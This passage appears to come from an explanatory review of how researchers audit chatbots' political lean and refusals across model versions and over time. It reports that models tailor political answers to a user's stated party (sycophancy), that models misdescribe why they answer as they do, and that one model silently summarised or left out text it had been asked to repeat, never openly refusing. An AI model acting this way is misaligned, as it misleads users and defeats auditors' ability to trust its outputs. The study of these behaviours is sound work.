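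When the researchers added pressure, such as "or I will lose my job", the GPT-3.5 versions chose an option at least 81% of the time. The GPT-4 versions almost never did, and the later one did so least often. The March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 had answered the quiz when Weber and colleagues tested it, but by November of that year, an auditor repeating the exercise with prompts like these would have had almost no answers to score.

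Leaving out the unanswered statements does not solve this problem. Some statements have little to do with politics, such as one about whether astrology explains many things. If a cautious release rejects astrology but declines to answer about taxes, its score is based on a different set of statements from its predecessor's. With the published weights, omitting an answer also has the same effect as answering "agree", since both add zero to the sum.

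Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer political questionnaires far more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz. When a chatbot refused, they repeated the instruction up to five times. Sonnet 4 regularly chose an answer while remarking on the complexity of the debate. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was picking an option arbitrarily because the user insisted. Arbitrary picks still produce a point on the chart, which a reader could mistake for the model's position.

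The Brookings researchers suspect that Anthropic added safeguards. They had used the consumer products, so they could not tell whether the safeguards were in the model's post-training or its system prompt.

Among the chatbots that did answer, Brookings found little change from the results that researcher David Rozado published in 2024. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass after changes Musk had publicly announced. The study collected three answers per question and did not test the differences statistically, so it could have detected only large shifts. Its results for the other chatbots are therefore compatible with the small drift that other researchers report.

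Free answers avoid the forced choice, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to take a clear stance on the quiz's statements in blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts. It mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its own prose. The reverse never happened. For a small model by the French company Mistral, the number was 23. Among the answers that changed on economic statements, about two-thirds moved from left to right.

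Even small changes in wording had large effects. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, it scored −1.5 and −1.9, but when they told it to state its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. That difference is larger than the one Weber and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Free answers were only a little steadier, and GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 13 of the statements depending on the request. If two research groups each test one version and word their prompts differently, they could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between versions.

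### Other questionnaires

The Political Compass was not designed as a scientific instrument, and its makers have published little about how they wrote or tested the statements. OpenAI also argues in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* that multiple-choice tests like it cover only a narrow part of what people ask. Questionnaires with a stronger scientific basis do not always show the same change between versions.

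In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, with the Political Compass on 11 models. They gave each model every statement in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version expressing the opposite view, using ten different requests for a response. Most of the answers were free text, and a second model classified each as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

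Their score is net agreement with right-wing statements minus net agreement with left-wing statements, divided by two. Net agreement is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree. A model that agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 10%, but agrees and disagrees equally with right-wing ones, scores (0 − 0.7) / 2 = −0.35. A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so a habit of agreeing doesn't affect this score, although it moves the Political Compass score by more than two points on the social axis. The strength of agreement doesn't affect this score either.

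On this scale GPT-4 was close to the centre, as it was when Faulborn and colleagues scored the Political Compass statements in the same way. GPT-3.5 was clearly left of centre on both, but the Political Compass statements exaggerated its lean, which made the two models look further apart than they did on the survey items. One pair of statements shows how this can happen. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing, and that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Both statements concern public assistance, so the model's apparent position on this issue depends on which one the questionnaire includes.

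Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the answers because the classifier was unsure of them, and this may have removed more answers from models that answered vaguely. Their GPT-3.5 snapshot, from January 2024, was also newer than their GPT-4 snapshot, from June 2023, so the comparison does not follow the order of release. Finally, a survey used with people for decades may not measure the same thing in a language model.

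Grok is a more recent example of questionnaires disagreeing. It had moved to the right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, but when the Brookings researchers then gave it Pew's quiz, the result placed it among the "establishment liberals", on the left of Pew's scale. An auditor with only the Pew result would not have described Grok as right-wing.

### Model size as a rival explanation

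A new release may be larger or smaller than the one it replaces, and size alone may affect the score. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German tool that compares a voter's answers to 38 statements with the positions of the parties. They converted each model's agreement with five parties into imaginary seats in parliament, then averaged the positions of those seats on a scale from the left party Die Linke to the far-right AfD. On average, the smallest models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, leaned 9% to the left of centre, the medium ones, with 32 billion, 14%, and the largest, with 70 billion, 22%.

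By comparison, the effect of a newer release was small. Exler and colleagues compared Llama 2 and Llama 3, two generations of Meta's open models, at a similar size and found that the newer generation leaned about 3 percentage points further left. Translating the statements between German and English moved a model's score by 3.5 points on average. If a developer replaced a small model with a large one from the next generation, the change in size could affect the score more than all the other differences between them. However, the estimate for newer releases rests on only two pairs of models, and Liu, Panwang and Gu reported a drift in the opposite direction, to the right, for ChatGPT.

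Size may also affect how readily a model takes sides. The Wahl-O-Mat allows "neutral", and Exler and colleagues' formula gives a neutral answer half a point of agreement with every party that said yes or no. A model that always answered "neutral" would agree about equally with all five parties and land near the centre. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found that smaller models often stayed neutral, particularly in English. Larger models may therefore appear further left partly because they answer yes or no more readily.

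The evidence on model size is mixed. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, which tested seven open models in 14 languages with 11 paraphrases of each statement, also found larger models further toward the libertarian left. Faulborn and colleagues saw little effect when they compared models of 7 billion parameters with siblings of 13 or 40 billion. Those gaps are smaller than the one between 8 and 70 billion, so the results may not conflict. The results also may not apply to commercial chatbots. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) report that closed models scored markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not generally publish the sizes of their models, so an outsider comparing two of their releases cannot correct for size.

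### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

Language models tend to adapt their answers to a user's stated or implied views, which researchers call sycophancy. A questionnaire contains hints about who sent it, because few people outside research ask a chatbot to rate 62 political statements with a single letter. To test whether this affects audits, Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models from five developers the Political Compass and items from two Pew surveys, and varied one introductory sentence. The user claimed to be a conservative Republican in one version and a progressive Democrat in another. The standard version had no introduction.

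Without an introduction, all six models leaned left. On the 500 Pew items that most divide American voters, their answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time. The Republican introduction lowered this to 14–43%, a much larger change than the Democratic one, which raised it to 85–93%. An introduction from a university researcher who studies AI made almost no difference, which suggests that the models already treated the questionnaire as coming from such a researcher.

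A follow-up experiment supports this reading. Before each answer, the researchers asked the models which option the person asking wanted to hear. When the prompt included no introduction, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. When asked to describe the likely sender, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their responses. But a model's account of why it answers as it does can be wrong. The introduction may also have worked partly as an instruction to write like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against this because the models that started furthest left moved most. That pattern is weak evidence with only six models, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right under either explanation.

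Whichever mechanism is at work, it can change the result of comparing two versions. On Törnberg and Schimmel's combined economic and social score, which runs from −2 to 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored −1.12 and GPT-5 scored −1.07 without an introduction. An auditor would have concluded that nothing had changed. When a conservative Republican asked, GPT-4o scored −0.50 and GPT-5 scored +0.47, almost a full point further to the right.

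Suppose instead that a new release gives every kind of user the same answers as the old one, but treats a bare questionnaire as coming from an average voter rather than an academic. Its audit score would move to the right, although users who mentioned their politics would get the same answers as before. Törnberg and Schimmel found that three ordinary personas (a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American") shifted the answers only slightly compared with no introduction, so the effect would be small. But most of the differences researchers have reported between versions are small too.

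### When a constant error cancels

Researchers who use these questionnaires know many of their problems. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the Political Compass reduces complex beliefs to a few fixed choices, but defends it as a consistent basis for comparing many models. It cites Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on different tests. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) calls much of the research methodologically poor, but argues that so many studies agree on a left-wing lean that it must exist.

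For comparisons between versions, the defence can go further. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high still measures weight loss correctly. If the Political Compass places every model two points too far left, the error should disappear when the auditor subtracts one version's score from the other's. In symbols,

measured change = (P_new − P_old) + (E_new − E_old)

where P is the position a model takes in the setting the auditor cares about, and E is the error that the questionnaire adds. The second bracket is zero if the error is the same for both versions.

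This argument is good when the questionnaire distorts both versions' answers in the same way, which is most plausible for neighbouring versions with the same base model and similar post-training. It fails when the error changes between releases, as it can with all the problems described above. GPT-4 used the "strongly" options far less than GPT-3.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined questions that Sonnet 4 answered. Asking in Spanish moved GPT-3.5's answers to the right and GPT-4o's to the left. GPT-5 adapted to a conservative user more than GPT-4o did. An auditor therefore has little reason to assume that new post-training leaves these errors unchanged.

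Agreement among many studies supports the claim that models lean left, because the lean is large compared with most of the errors. But the differences between versions are often only a point or so on a 20-point scale, about as large as the effect of changing a verb in the prompt, so this agreement doesn't help show that a model's lean has changed.

An auditor can check whether the error is constant by repeating the comparison under varied conditions. Both versions get the questions in several wordings and more than one language, in free-text and multiple-choice formats, and from users with different stated politics. The auditor then looks more at how much the difference between versions varies than at the scores themselves. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' data, the economic move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 passes one such check because it is leftward in all three languages, but the move from GPT-3.5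 to GPT-4o fails it. Reporting each version's share of refusals, "strongly" answers and "agree" answers also helps, because a jump in any of them suggests that the newer model is responding to the format differently.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations that people worry about and limiting claims to those situations. An auditor concerned about voters would then ask the questions that voters ask. *Changing Tunes* takes a similar approach with 200 questions based on actual changes in regulation, and reports a small rightward drift over 36 weeks that often coincided with new releases.

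## Months of repeated questioning through developers' programming interfaces

Questioning two versions once each can show that their answers differ, but not when the difference appeared. To date a change, researchers ask a model the same questions daily or weekly for months. They can then compare the date with the timing of the developer's releases, news events and changes in their own procedure. A sudden shift that persists is called a step change, and a gradual movement over weeks is called drift.

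### Twelve models during the 2024 US election

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, one plain and 21 with an added phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". According to Fortune (2025), they collected more than 16 million responses. The researchers spent $33,482, not counting credits from OpenAI and Google.

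They sorted the questions by whether the answers ought to change during the campaign, and added 32 questions from standard tests.

| Type of question | Number | Example | Likely reason for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should not move with events | 158 | What was the debate around healthcare before 2024? | The model or the service around it changed |
| May move with events | 415 | Which candidate do voters think will handle the economy best? | The model or service changed, or search found new pages |
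| Unrelated to the election | 32 | Problems from maths, general-knowledge and medical tests | A general change, not one aimed at election answers |

The unrelated questions are a negative control. To save money, the researchers asked them only once a week, so they can date a general change only to within a week.

Eight of the models could not search the web: three versions of Claude, four of GPT and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The four that could were a model from the search company Perplexity and versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro that the researchers had connected to Google Search. A model without search can receive news only if its developer changes something, so comparing GPT-4o with its search version helps separate the effect of events from the effect of updates.

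Cen and colleagues used the programming interfaces because chat services at the time limited how many questions a user could ask and adapted answers to the user's earlier chats. They set the temperature to zero for most models. They asked for answers of at most 100 words and cut each one off after 128 tokens.

### Measuring the distance between answers

The answers were free text, and nobody could read millions of them. Cen and colleagues used a small language model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each model and question, they averaged the embeddings over the whole period and measured how far each day's answer was from that average:

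distance = 1 − (u · m) / (|u| |m|)

Here u is the embedding of the day's answer and m is the average. The distance is 0 if u and m point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers then averaged the distances over a group of questions, using only the plain versions, and plotted the averages by date.

This works for any kind of answer, but it doesn't show what changed. A switch from support to opposition could produce the same distance as a new apology at the start of every answer. The researchers warn against comparing the size of the distances between models.

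Measuring from the average also makes changes near the middle of the study hard to see. Suppose a model switches from one answer to a slightly different one partway through. If w is the share of days before the switch, the plotted distance jumps by about (2w − 1) times the real distance between the two answers. If the switch comes halfway through, w is 0.5 and the jump is zero, because both answers are equally far from the average.

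The halfway point was 17 September. A lasting change on 3 September or 2 October would have appeared at about a quarter of its real size, and a change on 24 September would have appeared at about a ninth. A flat line in mid-September is therefore weak evidence that a model stayed the same. An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring change from the first week's answers instead. Cen and colleagues published their data, so anyone could redo the calculation that way.

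### Three dates on which answers changed

The plots show step changes on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October step occurred because the researchers had requested GPT-4o by its undated name, which OpenAI switched from the 13 May snapshot to the 6 August snapshot between 2 and 3 October. As expected, the step appears only in GPT-4o, though a later passage in the paper contradicts this by placing it only in the search version of GPT-4o. We can't tell from the switch whether new data or new tuning changed the answers, but we can rule out the news and other companies' decisions as causes.

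An outsider can make this match only if the developer publishes which snapshot a name points to. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that only two of nine developers keep a central list of this kind. Since May 2024, DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for several successive versions.

Cen and colleagues could not explain the abrupt change in answers on 3 September. It appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was prominent in prediction and exit-poll questions but absent from some categories, including questions about the election process. The change in wording was slight. When asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had typically begun by saying that an accurate prediction was not possible. From 3 September, it typically began with an apology and said it could not predict the result with any certainty.

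The paper's details suggest that new information probably did not cause the step, because these models had no search and Claude's answer was still out of date afterward. It described the nominees as unconfirmed, although the Democrats had nominated Kamala Harris on 5 August. New weights probably did not cause it either for two of the Claude models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the researchers requested them as dated snapshots. Anthropic could still have changed the software around them.

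The two companies might have tightened their election safeguards on the same day. The vote was two months away, and 3 September was the first working day after the Labor Day weekend, a natural time to release changes. Cen and colleagues suggest that developers may have adjusted their systems in response to events such as debates. But if OpenAI had changed GPT-4o, the search version should probably have changed too, and it shows no step on 3 September. It does show a step on 2 October, so a change of snapshot could show up in its results.

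A change on the researchers' side would explain why two companies' models shifted together. According to a footnote in the paper, the researchers switched to a different Perplexity model on 3 September, so they were changing the study's set-up around that date. If the same edit altered the instructions or the software that sent the questions, several models' answers could have changed at once. The researchers used different software for the search versions of GPT-4o and Claude, which would explain why those versions' answers did not shift suddenly.

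The main evidence against this explanation is that Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no step either, but its answers varied so much from day to day that a small change could have gone unnoticed. A fault on the auditor's side therefore seems the most likely cause, though this is an inference that nothing in the paper confirms.

The published data allow some checks. If the answers to the maths and medical questions also shifted in early September, election safeguards were not the cause. If Claude's and GPT's answers changed in the same way, for instance by becoming shorter, a change in the researchers' instructions would be a more plausible cause. In a new study, an auditor could also test an open model on their own computer, keeping its weights and software fixed. Any sudden change in its answers would then have to come from the auditor's procedure.

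On 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses shifted on questions whose answers may change with events, but not on the others. The day before, it had written that its forecast for Harris "still reflects a net unfavorable rating". On the 24th, it referred instead to "the challenges she faces in public perception". Cen and colleagues see this as a possible change in how the model portrays her likability. Two sentences from consecutive days are weak evidence for that, because the models' wording also varied when nothing was known to have changed.

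### Noise and cut-off answers

Answers fluctuated from day to day even at a temperature of zero. Cen and colleagues ruled out randomness in the models because of that setting, but did not explain the fluctuations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a likely cause. A service processes many customers' requests together and spreads them over different machines. Both practices affect the rounding in its calculations, so the probabilities vary slightly between identical requests.

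At a temperature of zero, even a small difference in the computation can change the first word of an answer, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. A developer who moved a model to new hardware might therefore abruptly change the wording of many answers without changing the model.

The 128-token limit made some comparisons unreliable. The versions with search often began by summarising the question and were cut off before answering it. These fragments resembled one another, so the models seemed more stable than they were. This may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search shows none of the step changes seen without search. GPT-4o with search had another step change around 11 and 12 October, when the number of incomplete answers rose. A change in response length could have caused it, even if the model's full answers would have stayed the same.

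Averaging over models can also hide the cause of a change. Cen and colleagues asked the models which candidate best fitted each of 27 descriptions, such as "trustworthy" or "divisive", and compared the answers before and after Harris's nomination. Joe Biden's share fell for nearly every description. The averages combine models with and without search, so the decline could come largely from models that were reading current news. The researchers stress that the comparison does not show the nomination caused the change.

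### Monitoring refusals on 421 topics

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, a system that tracks only refusals. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, which polls Americans on public issues, and added 20 that are heavily censored in China. For these 421 topics they collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages and used a fixed version of each, so that later edits could not affect the results.

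Every two weeks, the system sends each page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek with the instruction "repeat after me". DeepSeek also receives a Chinese translation. The system counts a refusal if the service returns an error for unsafe content or if the answer contains a phrase from that model's list, such as "I can't repeat". The researchers compiled each list by reading the model's answers from the first round.

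In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less, so this difference has a publicly known cause. But the count exaggerates how much more often GPT-5 complied, because GPT-5 sometimes left out parts of a page or offered a summary without openly refusing, and the system does not count such answers as refusals. The researchers also had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5, and any phrase they missed would lower its measured refusal rate.

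DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan show the same problem. In February 2025 it refused to repeat the Wikipedia page, and in April it instead wrote its own text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A count of refusals would record this as greater openness, although users still didn't get the page.

### The apparent rises on Israel and abortion

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. Negotiations over a ceasefire in Gaza were in the news, and Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have responded to outside pressure. GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation filter showed no such rise.

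Each topic has about ten pages, so the rise amounts to roughly four more refused pages, and the system asked about each page only once per round. If GPT-4.1's underlying behaviour stayed the same, any page that got a different result the second time was equally likely to have changed in either direction. Four such pages would all change in the same direction one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴), so it is not surprising to find this in at least one of hundreds of topics. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 refused 173 of the pages in some rounds and repeated them in others.

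The refusals may also have had little to do with Israel. The length of the text was a stated reason in about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals. On 15 August, the researchers began shortening and resubmitting pages that a model had refused as too long. Both Israel readings came after that date, so the new procedure probably doesn't explain the rise between them, but it makes earlier rates hard to compare with later ones.

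*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, from a separate monitoring project, reports 37 suspected changes in 2025 at seven of the ten providers it covered, but none in the 19 OpenAI services it checked. In its two weeks of GPT-4.1 data from August 2025, the probabilities fluctuated around a steady average, which makes new weights or new general instructions less likely. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the checks ignored small shifts and used a single letter as the prompt, so a filter for a specific topic would not have affected the results.

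The rise on abortion was smaller. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's rate rose from 0% to 20%, or two pages ("History of abortion" and "Medical abortion"). Its answers referred to "potentially dangerous procedural details" and medical dosages. GPT-4.1 reached 30%, or three pages, about a week later. On 3 September, the Texas legislature passed a bill that allows private lawsuits against distributors of abortion medication.

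Dai and colleagues then sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it in less obvious ways the other 12 times. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular monitoring had recorded no refusal of that page.

These repetitions show how misleading a single request can be, but they also support a real rise in GPT-4.1's refusals. "Abortion" was a newly refused page, and if the model had always refused it 88% of the time, it would have answered in two earlier rounds only 1.4% of the time (0.12²). The researchers have no set of 100 answers from before the rise, which would have settled whether it was real. They also did not repeat the requests with GPT-5, whose refusals had coincided with the Texas bill. Metaxa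 and Engler (2026) report in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that GPT-5's refusal rate was back to its usual level a week later.

Even if both rises were real, their timing would not show that the news caused them. Gaza was in the news for most of 2025, so a change on almost any date would have coincided with some event there. AI Watchman follows 52 topic categories for several models, and in most weeks a reader could find a recent event to match whichever category rose most. The dates are also imprecise, because a round takes about ten days and the system records the day it finishes. GPT-5 may therefore have produced some of the answers dated 2 September in late August.

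If OpenAI had changed its policy in response to the Texas bill, refusals should have lasted beyond one round and been concentrated on pages about obtaining the medication by post. GPT-5's stated reasons concerned medical procedures and doses, which suggests a safety rule about dangerous instructions. But Dai and colleagues note that a model's explanation of its refusal can be wrong, and they write that they can only speculate about the cause. Metaxa, who worked on both publications, now says the rise on Israel "may have" happened.

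Asking the provider may not help either. The researchers who ran the log-probability checks asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two would not give details.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested a pseudo-scientific claim about human genetics on GPT-5.1 Chat, which refused to rate it in 6 of 20 runs at one check and in 3 of 20 at the next. A difference that small could easily be random. If the researchers had asked only once at each check, they would have had about a one-in-four chance of recording a refusal followed by an answer, and might have reported that the model had become more willing to answer.

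One round of AI Watchman, which asks each question once, costs about $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5, so asking every question 100 times would cost thousands of dollars per round. It is cheaper to ask each question once and repeat only those whose answers seem to have changed. The auditor should also repeat a sample of the other questions from the start, as a baseline.

### Thirty-six weeks of political answers

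*Changing Tunes* questioned models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week and found that their answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often at new releases. The size of the drift varied by model and across the 12 political topics. The answers also became less certain, with more hedging.

If most of the movement happened at releases, the drift may consist of steps. Suppose three companies each replace their model once, in weeks 8, 17 and 29, and each new model is one point further to the right than the old one. The average then moves right by a third of a point three times, which with some noise looks like a gradual trend affecting all the models. An auditor therefore has to plot each model separately and mark its release dates.

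Some shifts will coincide with releases by chance. Suppose a company makes five releases in 36 weeks, and the auditor counts any shift in the week of a release or the week after. These two-week windows cover 10 of the 36 weeks, so about 28% of randomly timed shifts would fall within them. Saying that shifts "often" coincide with releases supports a link only if the share is well above 28%. Even a strong link would not show whether new data, tuning or the serving configuration caused the shifts.

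The increase in hedging may explain part of the movement to the right. If a model's answers lean slightly left and a new release adds doubt or opposing arguments, the answers move toward neutral. The scale records this as a rightward shift, even though the model has not adopted any right-wing position. Milder answers moved GPT-4 toward the centre of the Political Compass in a similar way. An auditor could test this explanation by checking whether answers that began right of centre moved left over the same weeks.

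The answers may also have changed because the questions are based on regulations that changed. A release with a later knowledge cutoff may have been trained on text about a new rule and its early effects, so its answer about tariffs, for example, could change because the tariffs did. Such a change might be an evidence update, but a left–right score would not distinguish it from a change in the developer's policy. Control questions about regulations that stayed the same would help, as did the election study's questions whose answers should not have changed with events.

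The idea that a chatbot's answers need regular checking goes back to a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. According to Metaxa and Engler, the study found large changes over time, including worse performance on some mathematics and programming tasks. It compared now-obsolete versions that OpenAI openly presented as different, so it measured the effect of known updates and did not reveal hidden ones.

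These studies relied mainly on programming interfaces, except possibly *Changing Tunes*, whose summary does not specify how the researchers reached the models. Results obtained through programming interfaces may not apply to the chat products most people use. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the genetics claim in all 15 runs on the web but never refused through the programming interface. Chat products can also change both gradually and abruptly. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), most chatbots' answers drifted slowly over 25 days, while Mistral's changed suddenly in the middle of the month.

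## Daily questioning of consumer chat services

Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude in a browser can usually choose little more than a model name from a menu. The developer controls the version, routing, system prompt and search behind that name, and can change any of them without telling the user.

A comparison of two models can therefore give different results in the chat product than through a programming interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) scored eight kinds of behaviour, some desirable and some not, in GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much undesirable behaviour through the programming interface as in ChatGPT, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and ChatGPT did somewhat worse than the programming interface. An auditor who used only the programming interface would have overestimated how much ChatGPT users gained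 from the newer model.

Chat products and programming interfaces can also differ in their sources and faults. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, reports that the two display different websites and pages. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes in its coding and agent products, none of which affected the programming interface.

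Developers have dismissed audits for testing models through programming interfaces instead of consumer chat services. When journalists tested models' election answers this way in 2024, a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public uses a different product. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* points out that voters may still encounter the tested models in apps that other companies build on them, so both the interfaces and the chat services are worth auditing.

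### Thirty days of scores from five chatbots

For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, the independent researcher Oleg Vasilyev questioned five configurations of chat products every day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The configurations were Mistral's Vibe in Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at High and Max effort.

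One prompt listed 40 actions of the last four US administrations, such as the Affordable Care Act and the universal tariffs of Donald Trump's second term. The chatbot scored each from −5 to +5 for its net effect on the long-term flourishing of the US population over 50 years, and added a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a short comment. The prompt tied the scores to rough quantities, so that 3 points meant about 10,000 to 50,000 lives or 0.3–1% of national income. A second prompt listed 15 hypothetical reforms, such as abolishing the electoral college. The chatbot rated the size of each reform's effect from 1 to 5, with no negative scores, and how much experts disagree about it.

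Vasilyev ran both prompts twice a day on each configuration, using a fresh temporary chat each time so that earlier conversations could not influence the answers. Over 30 days this produced 5 × 30 × 2 × 55 = 16,500 judgements. The order of the items changed every day but was the same for both runs that day.

To measure change over time, Vasilyev compared scores for the same item on days that were d days apart:

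drift(d) = average of |score on day t + d − score on day t|

The average covers all such pairs of days, all items and all four ways of pairing the runs. When d is zero, the formula compares the two runs from the same day, which measures the chatbot's noise. The table shows the results for the presidential actions.

| Comparison | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27–0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
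| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46–0.62 (Mistral about 1.0) |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67–0.88 (the two Opus settings 0.38) |

For every chatbot except Mistral, scores differed less over 25 days than they did between chatbots. Two configurations gave the same action scores with opposite signs in only about 4% of same-day comparisons, and all five ranked the four administrations in the same order. Vasilyev concludes that the judgements are robust but warns that they may still be wrong, since models trained on similar data may share errors.

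Part of the apparent drift comes from the study's design. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes this mainly to the new order of the items, because one more day of news could hardly change the verdict on a law from 2010. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by another 0.06 to 0.14 points, excluding Mistral. Shuffling the list may therefore have mattered as much as three weeks of updates and news. The study can't fully separate the two effects because the order changed every day. Running the list in a second order on the same day would have separated them.

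The drift measure can also miss small or brief shifts. Suppose a chatbot at first scores an action −2 half the time and −3 the other half, and weeks later always scores it −3. Its average score has moved by half a point, but the average difference between an early answer and a late one is 0.5 points, the same as its same-day noise at the start, so the noise can hide the shift. A brief shift can disappear in an average over the whole month.

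The overall figures also don't show which items were most disputed. Scores for Trump's reshaping of the federal judiciary ran from −5 to +5. Joe Biden's expansion of parole and asylum admissions received a positive score in 54% of answers, a negative one in 29% and zero in 17%. The federal response to Covid-19 under Trump was among the least disputed items, but the prompt described it as "Downplaying of the virus". A description that already contains a verdict probably makes the scores more stable than a neutral one would.

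### Three changes in the services

Vasilyev plotted each configuration's average answers by day to find shorter changes, and three stood out. The averages use each score's distance from zero, because positive and negative scores for the actions would otherwise cancel out. A lower average means milder judgements in either direction.

| Measure | Sonnet 5: usual days → six unusual days | Mistral: before → after 27 September | Opus 5 (High): four usual days → five unusual days |
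|---|---|---|---|
| Action scores, distance from zero | no significant change | 3.20 → 2.50 | 2.80 → 2.04 |
| Confidence on actions | no significant change | 4.05 → 2.92 | 3.16 → 2.68 |
| Reform scores | 3.67 → 3.41 | 3.80 → 3.16 | 3.80 → 3.47 |
| Comment length in characters | 71 → 83 | 31 → 90 (actions only) | about the same |
| Reported knowledge cutoff | January → August 2026 | not asked | May 2026 throughout |

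Vasilyev noticed a change in Sonnet 5 because he also asked the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff every day. Sonnet usually answered January 2026, but on 18–21 and 23–24 September it answered the end of August. On those six days it also wrote longer comments, rated the reforms as less beneficial and less contested, and scored actions zero about twice as often (4.6% against 2.1%).

To test whether this could be chance, Vasilyev compared the six days with every other way of choosing six days out of 29. Few or none of the 475,020 choices produced differences as large in comment length and contestedness. But this test treats the days as interchangeable, and the six fell close together, so another change in late September could have produced a similar result. Better evidence comes from 22 September, in the middle of this period, when Sonnet again reported January and both measures returned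 to their usual level for the day.

Vasilyev infers that Anthropic served a different model or configuration under the same name. *Claude Sonnet 5*, Anthropic's documentation page for the model, gives January as the cutoff. August doesn't match the next version either, since Anthropic lists June 2026 for Sonnet 5.5. A model trained on text up to the end of August would also have had to enter service less than three weeks later. That is possible, but different instructions could have changed both the reported date and the style of the answers without any new training. Asking the same questions through the programming interface on those days would have shown whether the change was confined to the chat product.

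**Mistral.** The answers changed at the same time as the interface. On 27 September the incognito mode became "Temporary chat", and the next day the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral was merging two parts of its product, Chat and Work, and had moved Vasilyev's account to the new version. From that day the comments were at least about three times as long, confidence fell by about a point, and the scores became milder. Scores for the actions also moved closer to the other chatbots', and the two daily runs agreed more often.

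The immediate cause is therefore known, but not which component made the answers more cautious. According to Mistral's documentation, the old Think mode ran on its Magistral reasoning models. Mistral's *Vibe* describes the new think setting as leading to "deeper, agentic workflows" but does not say which model runs it. A new model, a different amount of reasoning or new instructions could each have caused the change. Mistral also moved accounts in stages, so two people asking the same question on the same day could have reached different systems.

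This single change also explains most of the steady rise in Mistral's drift. The change falls between the two days in only 3% of pairs one day apart, but in 88% of pairs two weeks apart.

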